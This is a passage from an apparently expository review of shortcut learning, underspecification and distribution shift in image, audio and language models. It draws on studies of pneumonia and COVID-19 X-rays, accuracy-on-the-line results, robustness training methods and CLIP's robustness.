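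A held-out test would not have helped. On 10,000 fresh images from the pooled training settings, the colour rule would score 85%, give or take 0.7 points, and the shape rule would score ten points less. Both scores would accurately reflect the rules' risks in those settings. A developer who chose by test score would therefore pick the colour rule, and a larger test set would only increase their confidence in that choice.

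Comparing the two training settings shows that colour is the less stable cue. It is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. Shuffling the data together before splitting it hides this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise MNIST for the same reason. Its creators mixed the two groups of writers so that training and test images would match, which discarded information about which cues stay the same from one group to the other. Arjovsky and colleagues propose a training method that uses such differences, though *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that it fails on some variants of the coloured digits.

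The changed setting is deliberately harsh, because it reverses the meaning of the colours. If colour had only become less reliable, the colour rule would still have been the better choice as long as colour was right more than 75% of the time.

### X-rays that give away the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a shortcut of this kind in real medical images. The researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on held-out patients from both and on 3,807 images from a hospital network in Indiana.

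In the data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled them also counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

This difference makes the hospital a very good cue. Mount Sinai supplied about 91.5% of the pooled images with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

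$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 0.915 - 0.201) \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program on their test images. Their network scored as follows.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Both training hospitals, mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The mixed score is far higher than the score at either hospital alone. Within one hospital, the network has to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. The mixed test often pairs a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH, and the network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. The network did no worse in Indiana than within the hospitals it had trained on, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 mainly shows that 0.931 was too high. The Indiana estimate is also rough, with a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images there showed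 pneumonia.

To check whether an X-ray shows where it was taken, the researchers trained another network to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The small metal markers that show left and right were a strong clue, but most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A model built for one hospital could have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency scans were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

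A network can recognise the hospital, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia model did, so Zech and colleagues varied how informative the hospital was. Each training cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients there but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. This is good evidence that the model used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The evidence that it also became worse at detecting pneumonia is weaker, because the intervals for the Indiana scores overlap.

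### COVID-19 and the perfect confounder

When COVID-19 arrived, several groups trained X-ray models on positive images from one source and negative images from another. In such data, every systematic difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly, so a program that only recognised the source would have an AUC of 1.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive images, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their models did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images, where the positives and negatives came from the same region, though from different periods and partly from different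 hospitals. These models also did well on held-out images and badly on the first dataset.

The researchers looked for the cues in three ways. First, they computed saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left-right markers, printed arrows and image edges. Second, they trained networks to turn negative images into positive-looking ones and back. These networks changed the lungs in ways that made medical sense, so the data contained real signs of disease, but they also added and removed markers and altered the borders. Third, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The swap is the most convincing test because it changed only the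 markers, which carry no information about a patient's lungs.

Model complexity did not seem to explain the drop, since simpler models had the same gap. Differing definitions of a positive case did not seem to explain it either. The Spanish dataset relied on laboratory tests, so some of its positive patients may have had normal-looking lungs, but the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

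A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable X-ray models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### When the data leave the choice open

In the coloured digits, the colour rule has a lower risk than the shape rule on the training distribution. But often many different models have nearly the same risk, and ERM gives no basis for choosing between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, even with the training data and the type of model fixed.

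D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic. Each infected person initially infects $\beta$ others a day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so case counts from the first weeks determine only that difference. The rate is 0.1 a day both with $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$ and with $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But by the standard formula, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 1.5% in the first version and 30% in the second. In their simulations, the result depended on the starting value of $D$ used in the fitting.

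Neural networks have millions of such undetermined values. Training usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes these choices. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million other images, varying only how the last stage of training began. They gave all the copies stress tests, which are sets of inputs that each check one kind of behaviour. The figures below are average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

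| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings and positions) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Two randomly chosen copies of ResNet-50 typically differ by about 0.1 points on ordinary images and by nearly 3 points on pixelated ones. The score on ordinary images did not predict which copy would do better on corrupted images, since the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero.

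Still, the differences between copies are much smaller than the drop in accuracy they all share. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, losing 56 points on average, and the seed made only a slight difference to that loss. On ObjectNet, the seed hardly mattered. D'Amour and colleagues regard varying the seed as a conservative test, because it samples only a few of the models that could have reached the same score.

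The random seed mattered more in the language experiments. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, with different seeds to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which one of the candidates was identified by occupation. The grammar determined the right answer, but a model could also rely on whether women mostly do that job. Across the versions, the correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier comparison of different types of model had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed had about as large an effect as changing the type of model. More accurate versions were not noticeably more stereotyped, so a model did not need the stereotype to score well.

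D'Amour and colleagues' evidence from medical imaging is weaker. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set. Ten models for skin conditions also varied in performance on particular skin types, but chance could explain this for three of the four types the researchers examined.

### Telling the two problems apart

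In the coloured-digits example, the shortcut is a wrong cue that predicts the training labels better than the right one. Underspecification is a different problem, in which the training data don't determine which cue the model will use. In the original version of the example, colour is right 85% of the time in training and shape 75%, so retraining with another seed would produce another network that relies mostly on colour, and more data of the same kind would not change this. If Arjovsky and colleagues had instead flipped no labels and coloured every training digit correctly, both cues would be right every time. Training could then produce a network that relies on colour, shape, or some mixture, depending on details of the search that nobody chose for that purpose.

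The difference affects what a developer can do about it. If the data favour the shortcut, the model that would work in deployment has a lower test score, and choosing by test score rejects it. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the surgical ink which doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink carried information from the doctor's examination that the photograph of the skin may not have contained, so a model that ignored it would have done worse on the test set. If the data leave the choice open, a good model may exist with exactly the same test score, and the developer needs some other test to find it. Digits with the colours swapped would do. (A system trained to act has the same problem when more than one goal fits its training.)

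Retraining with several seeds can help diagnose the failure. If the copies fail in different ways, the data did not determine which solution the model would learn. If they all fail in the same way, either problem could be the cause, because training may favor the same easily learned cue every time. The two problems also occur together, since the seed can determine how heavily a model relies on a shortcut, as it did with BERT.

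### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) tests whether models that have already learned from a huge and varied collection of data are less easily misled by background sounds. The task is few-shot classification, in which a model learns a new class of sound from only one or five labelled examples. Each recording lays a foreground sound, such as a cough, over an unrelated background, such as church bells, that is 8 decibels quieter. In the ordinary version of the test, each class keeps the same backgrounds in the labelled examples and in the sounds to be classified. The altered version breaks this link between background and class.

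Many leading methods lost a lot of accuracy in the altered version. The change affected some methods very differently even though they had scored about the same in the ordinary version. The problem persisted when Abu Ayoub and colleagues used large pretrained audio models to process the sounds, so a lack of capacity can't explain it.

The one-example case is an extreme form of underspecification. A single clip of a cough over church bells, labelled "class A", doesn't show whether the label refers to the cough or the bells. A person would guess the cough because it is louder and because people rarely ask others to classify the background. The test also uses artificial mixtures with a deliberately strong link between sound and background, so although it shows that pretraining doesn't remove the weakness, it doesn't measure how often recordings in the field would trigger it.

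### Is a shortcut a property of the data?

A sceptic might say that a "shortcut" is just a cue somebody disapproves of. Nothing in a dataset marks which correlations are legitimate. Arjovsky and colleagues' definition partly supports the sceptic's view. They call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, and that expectation depends on which future we have in mind.

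The same cue can be good for one use and bad for another. If Zech and colleagues' model only read images from Mount Sinai and NIH, and pneumonia rates there stayed the same, the hospital would be a sensible starting point for estimating the probability of disease. Chest drains are a useful cue for counting past cases of pneumothorax in an archive, but not for diagnosing new ones in an emergency department.

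Much about a shortcut can be measured without judging where the model should be used. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a study of COVID-19 X-ray collections, uses networks that each respond to one suspected cue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can tell positive from negative cases, the cue predicts the label in that collection. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This doesn't show whether a particular model uses the cue, which takes a separate test such as DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps. Someone still has to judge where the model should be used, because a test score can't settle that, but once they have, they can measure whether the cue still predicts the label there.

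Some cues are harder to classify because they still predict the answer in deployment. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals as well as old ones. If COVID-19 rates differed between men and women everywhere, a model could use sex to raise its score at every hospital. Zech and colleagues make a similar point about portable scanners, which hospitals use for their sickest patients. A model that rated portable scans as more likely to show pneumonia might generalise well. In these cases, neither cue would be a shortcut by the definition used here. But the doctor already knows the patient's sex and which scanner took the picture, so a model that relied on them could pass a test at a new hospital without giving the doctor any new information about the patient's lungs.

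## Do higher scores, broader data or robust training carry over to new data?

In the coloured digits example, the model with the higher test score did worse on new data. To find out whether this is typical, researchers have tested many models on both an ordinary test set and a shifted one.

### Accuracy on the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise or simulated fog. Seven were natural shifts, which use unmodified pictures, including ImageNetV2, the test set from the ImageNet replication. A line relating the models' original ImageNet scores to their ImageNetV2 scores accounted for practically all the variation between models ($r^2 = 1.00$). On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings,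 $r^2$ was 0.95.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this to tasks other than sorting web photographs and to over 3,000 models, including neural networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours. They plotted each model's accuracy on both test sets after transforming the axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

| Trained on | Tested for shift on | Models | $R^2$ |
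|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, similar classes but collected differently | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered pictures of objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
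| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

This pattern is called accuracy on the line. A larger network, longer training or more examples from the same source usually moved a model along the line but not above it. On CIFAR-10, even networks trained on 1% of the data fell on the same line.

This is the strongest argument for using an ordinary test set. Someone choosing between two models for next year's satellite images would probably pick the better one by comparing their scores on this year's images.

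However, models can score much lower on new data even when their old test scores predict their new ones well. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks fell from 76% accuracy on ImageNet to 26% on ObjectNet, although ImageNet scores are good predictors of how models rank on ObjectNet. Test scores can therefore help people choose between models without showing whether any of them is good enough to use.

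### Why would there be a line?

The Ben-David bound from earlier allows accuracy on new data to vary widely between models with the same test score, so it doesn't explain the pattern. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does. The answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input is a list of $d$ numbers, centred on $\mu$ when $y = 1$ and on $-\mu$ when $y = -1$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier has a weight vector $\theta$, which we can take to have length 1, and answers with the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. Its accuracy is

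$$\text{acc}_P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Now let the centre move to $\alpha\mu + s\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction and $s$ the size of the move, and let the standard deviation change to $\gamma\sigma$. The same calculation gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + \frac{s}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The size of $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.003 when $d$ is 100,000, so the last term nearly vanishes. All linear classifiers then lie close to a single line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the slope is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%. Both lose more than seven points, but their order stays the same.

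The result depends on $\Delta$ being unrelated to $\theta$. This condition fails when an attacker picks the shift after seeing the model. It also fails when a shift makes a shortcut misleading, because the inputs then move in a direction the models have learned to use.

### Effective robustness

If a new training method raises accuracy on shifted data, the model may simply have become better at everything. Taori and colleagues separate the two effects with a measure called effective robustness. Let $\beta(x)$ be the accuracy that the line predicts on the shifted data for an ordinary model with test accuracy $x$. Then

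$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_Q(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_P(f))$$

For example, the line from the ImageNet replication predicts $1.11 \times 80 - 20.2 = 68.6\%$ on the new images for a model that scored 80% on the old ones. Suppose a new method raises a model's scores from 80% and 68.6% to 84% and 73.0%. It has gained 4.4 points on the new images, but its effective robustness is zero, since any ordinary model with a score of 84% should get about 73.0%. Another method leaves the old score at 80% and raises the new one to 71.6%. Its effective robustness is 3 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their lines on a transformed scale, so their values would differ slightly.)

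In this example, a buyer should still choose the model with 73.0%. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a model's accuracy on shifted data. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, shows why both measures matter. On a test that scores each model on the worst of several nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for ResNet-50 networks, the average relative robustness was −8.5 points. The method had lowered their accuracy on ordinary pictures so much that they also did worse on the difficult frames, though not as badly as the line predicted.

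### Where the pattern fails

Camelyon17 is a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their slides differently. Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between models' accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals and their accuracy at a new hospital. Among models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained large when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds can't fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation.

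Even plain random noise can weaken the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added it to CIFAR-10 pictures, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures, meaning that pixels that tend to vary together in the pictures also did so in the noise. Their theoretical model predicts this difference.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can make the correlation between test-set accuracy and accuracy on new data negative. To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to use incidental details of that example. Using these details may do little harm on the ordinary test set but a lot on new data, where they vary in other ways. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error on new data and identify which combinations of label noise and irrelevant features make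 it large.

*Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues, 2025) points out that changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ are especially common in tables of records, such as census or bank data, because the tables leave out relevant variables or because economic conditions change. The paper also shows how a line can appear for a bad reason. The researchers used census data to predict whether American workers earned more than $50,000. They rewrote each record as a sentence and used a language model to convert it into a list of numbers. Many of the classifiers they trained on these numbers gave everybody the same answer.

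Suppose 60% of people in one state and 70% in another earn less than $50,000. Classifiers that always answer "less" are 60% accurate in the first state and 70% accurate in the second, while those that always answer "more" are 40% and 30% accurate. If we plot each classifier's accuracy in one state against its accuracy in the other, they all fall on two points, so a line fits them perfectly even though none of them uses its input.

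### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the benchmarks couldn't have revealed harm from shortcuts, though many people have read accuracy on the line as a sign that such harm is rare in practice. If cows still mostly stand on grass in the new pictures, a model that relies on grass does well on both tests. The shift exposes the shortcut only if the background becomes misleading. The researchers derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a shortcut, and conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports their advice to prefer benchmarks without the line and to be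 wary of averages across datasets.

This advice could be circular. If researchers discarded every benchmark with a line, no result could show that shortcuts do little harm. The newer satellite images really did come from later years, so the line is good evidence about that kind of change, but weak evidence about a change that makes a shortcut misleading, such as using a pneumothorax model on patients who have no chest drain yet.

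A benchmark whose overall results follow a line can still contain many examples that don't. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several datasets and recorded which new examples each model got right. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of a given size on which models with higher test scores did worse, and checked the result on models left out of the search.

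On chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between accuracy on the old and new data was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. On wildlife photographs from a new camera, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000. The photographs in that subset tended to be infrared or to show partly hidden animals, while the other photographs looked more like the training data. On a benchmark of sketches, a search for such subsets found a clearly negative correlation for only 250 of 3,929 images.

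Average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls on most of the examples. Suppose a model that scores one point higher on the ordinary test scores 0.2 points lower on 77% of the new images and 3 points higher on the remaining 23%. Its average accuracy on the new images is then higher by $0.77 \times (-0.2) + 0.23 \times 3 \approx 0.5$ points.

The optimiser chose the images in these subsets to produce a negative correlation, so the subsets' size doesn't show how often a better model will fail a given group of patients. Random subsets still showed a positive correlation. Wrong test labels may also contribute to the negative correlation, since a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often, although the images that models most often misclassified showed almost no correlation. The chosen X-rays had much the same recorded diagnoses as the rest. The label "Pleural Other", for certain conditions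 of the lining around the lungs, applied to 68% of them and 61% of the full set. A hospital would therefore struggle to tell from its records which patients the better model was likely to fail.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

A developer who has no labels for new inputs might still be able to estimate a model's accuracy on them. One method uses the model's confidence. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of ordinary validation examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is the estimate. Another method uses the predictions of several models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracy on new data follows a line when plotted against their accuracy on the original data, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow nearly the same line. The developer can measure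 agreement without labels and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 models on 29 shifted datasets. It measured the rank correlation between predicted and true performance. The correlation is 1 if a method ranks the models exactly right and about 0 if the ranking is random.

| New data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models |
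|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds photographed against land | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Blond men in celebrity photographs | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Women with disease in chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The last three rows are subpopulation shifts, in which the new data consist entirely of a group that models handle badly. None of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 for blond men, and only one did for each of the other two groups. Yu and colleagues suggest that this happens because most blond people in the celebrity data are women, so a model trained with ERM confidently labels blond men as not blond. Methods that rely on confidence would then miss these errors. When the researchers split a different dataset by category,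 which didn't create a strong shortcut, the methods they tried worked well again.

These results concern label-free predictors, so they don't directly test whether ordinary accuracy predicts the ranking. The estimates for subpopulations are also rough, partly because there were only 30 models for each. The test group of blond men contained only 180 pictures, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 10 points on each model's accuracy.

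### Three ways to train for robustness

Developers can also change what they train a model to do. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the full name of the worst-group method from earlier. If $R_g(f)$ is the risk in group $g$, its objective is

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ R_g(f) \;=\; \min_f\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g R_g(f)$$

where $q$ ranges over all possible proportions of the groups. The two sides are equal because, as with worst-group accuracy, changing the groups' proportions can't make a model's average worse than its worst group. Group DRO offers no such protection against a new group or a change within one. A broader version guards against every distribution within some distance of the training data. Yu and colleagues consider it prone to excessive pessimism.

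The benefit of group DRO depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups. Suppose 95% of training birds appear against the background that matches their type. A model that uses only the background is then right 95% of the time, while one that uses the bird is right 90% of the time on every background. ERM selects the background model because its average accuracy is higher. Group DRO selects the bird model if the groups are combinations of bird and background, because the background model is always wrong for waterbirds on land. But suppose the developer groups the pictures by photography site instead, and the background matches the bird 93% of the time at one site and 97% at the other. The background model's worst-group accuracy is then 93%, which is still higher than the bird model's 90%, so group DRO selects the background model too.

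Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed alongside the coloured digits, uses differences between training settings. It splits the model into a representation $\phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. The same classifier must be the best possible one in every setting $e$:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

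This is hard to solve exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\cdot f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2}\, \right]$$

Here $w$ is a number that scales the model's output, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large if making the model more or less confident would reduce the loss in some training setting. In the coloured digits, the ideal log-odds for a prediction based on colour are $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ in one training setting and $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ in the other, so no single value suits both. For shape, they are $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$ in both, so there is no penalty. IRM can't detect a shortcut that is equally strong in every training setting.

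Data augmentation, the use of randomly altered training examples, is simpler and much more common. If $t$ is a random change, such as cropping, blurring or altering the colours, the objective is

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\ell(f(t(X)), Y)]$$

A model trained to ignore certain changes to its inputs may learn nothing about other changes. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

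The results were better when the new pictures differed in style, as in ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. A combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points and also beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points in plain accuracy. In medicine, Miller and colleagues found that strong augmentation greatly narrowed the spread between models on data from the new hospital in Camelyon17, but did not remove it.

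### DomainBed and what came after

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight newer training methods for unfamiliar domains, under equal conditions and with equally careful tuning. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven datasets. One of them, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A model trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth, and the test is repeated for each style. ERM did as well as or better than all eight alternatives, so some of the improvements reported earlier probably came from comparisons with weak baselines.

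Later methods have done somewhat better on average. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for GMoE, the best method in the paper's comparison. GMoE beats ERM by nearly 8 points on cartoons but is slightly behind on sketches, at 76.7% against 77.1%. GMoE also uses a newer kind of network, which may explain part of its gain.

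Another comparison, in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), gives averages of 78.6% for ERM, 79.1% for IRM and 77.9% for group DRO. Mixup, which augments the data by blending pairs of training examples, reached 80.2%. Group DRO minimises the worst loss among the training groups, but it did not improve the worst result on new groups, scoring 70.0% on the hardest of the four domains against 71.1% for ERM.

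These small differences may be due as much to the tests as to the methods. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that DomainBed's datasets, apart from the coloured digits, aren't designed around shortcuts. A method that removes shortcuts can't help much if no shortcut becomes misleading in the test. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to medical data and reversed them in the test. The special methods beat ERM noticeably only when the shortcut was extremely strong and ERM did worse than chance. Even then, they did much worse than ERM trained on data without the shortcut.

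Larger gains are possible with some information about the new data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that uses a few unlabelled examples from the new distribution. It reports improvements over ERM of 38.9 points on the waterbird pictures and 49.5 on the celebrity photographs, but only 6.6 on coloured digits. Such results may not transfer to another problem. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one shortcut benchmark did poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem being solved.

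### More data, or more varied data?

In Taori and colleagues' experiments, only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best-known example, a network also trained on 300 million Google images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.2 points, so quantity alone wasn't enough.

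The researchers also trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, which lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. This fits Miller and colleagues' theory, in which more data from $P$ can improve $\theta$ but contains no information about the direction of the shift. Data from elsewhere might contain it. When Miller and colleagues pretrained models on ImageNet, the wildlife models moved to a different line, but the satellite models stayed on the old one. They guess that this is because ImageNet shows animals from many angles, which helps with new wildlife cameras, while satellite images are always taken from directly above.

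CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made a much bigger difference. It was trained to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. This method, called zero-shot classification, needs no training on ImageNet's own examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with an ordinary network that had the same ImageNet accuracy.

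| Test images | ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Sketches of ImageNet's classes | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

On ImageNetV2, the replication's line predicts 64.4% for both models, so CLIP's effective robustness is nearly 6 points. The last row exaggerates the difference, because ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a ResNet-101 makes similar mistakes. CLIP's advantage also depends on the test. Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models only slightly above the ordinary line on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10.

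Adapting CLIP to a particular dataset can reduce this advantage. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to its features using ImageNet's training set, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. A company that adapts a broad model to its own data and checks only its own test set would see the gain but not the drop on shifted data.

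### Had CLIP seen it all before?

CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in the size of its training set, the variety of its pictures, its use of captions and its training objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, varied these factors separately. A CLIP-style model they trained on several hundred thousand ImageNet pictures with their original captions was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures. They concluded that the more varied training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

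The sketches and renditions lie outside ImageNet's distribution, but CLIP's training data may have included similar images, because the internet is full of drawings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, took a public collection of web images and removed those most similar to the test images, until the rest were no closer to the tests than ImageNet is. CLIP models trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests, but their overall performance stayed high. Near-copies of the test images therefore can't explain most of CLIP's success.

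A follow-up by an overlapping team, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed whole styles from the training data instead. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on renditions. The researchers concluded that training examples from the same domain explain a large part of CLIP's performance, and they described its apparent ability to handle new domains as an illusion.

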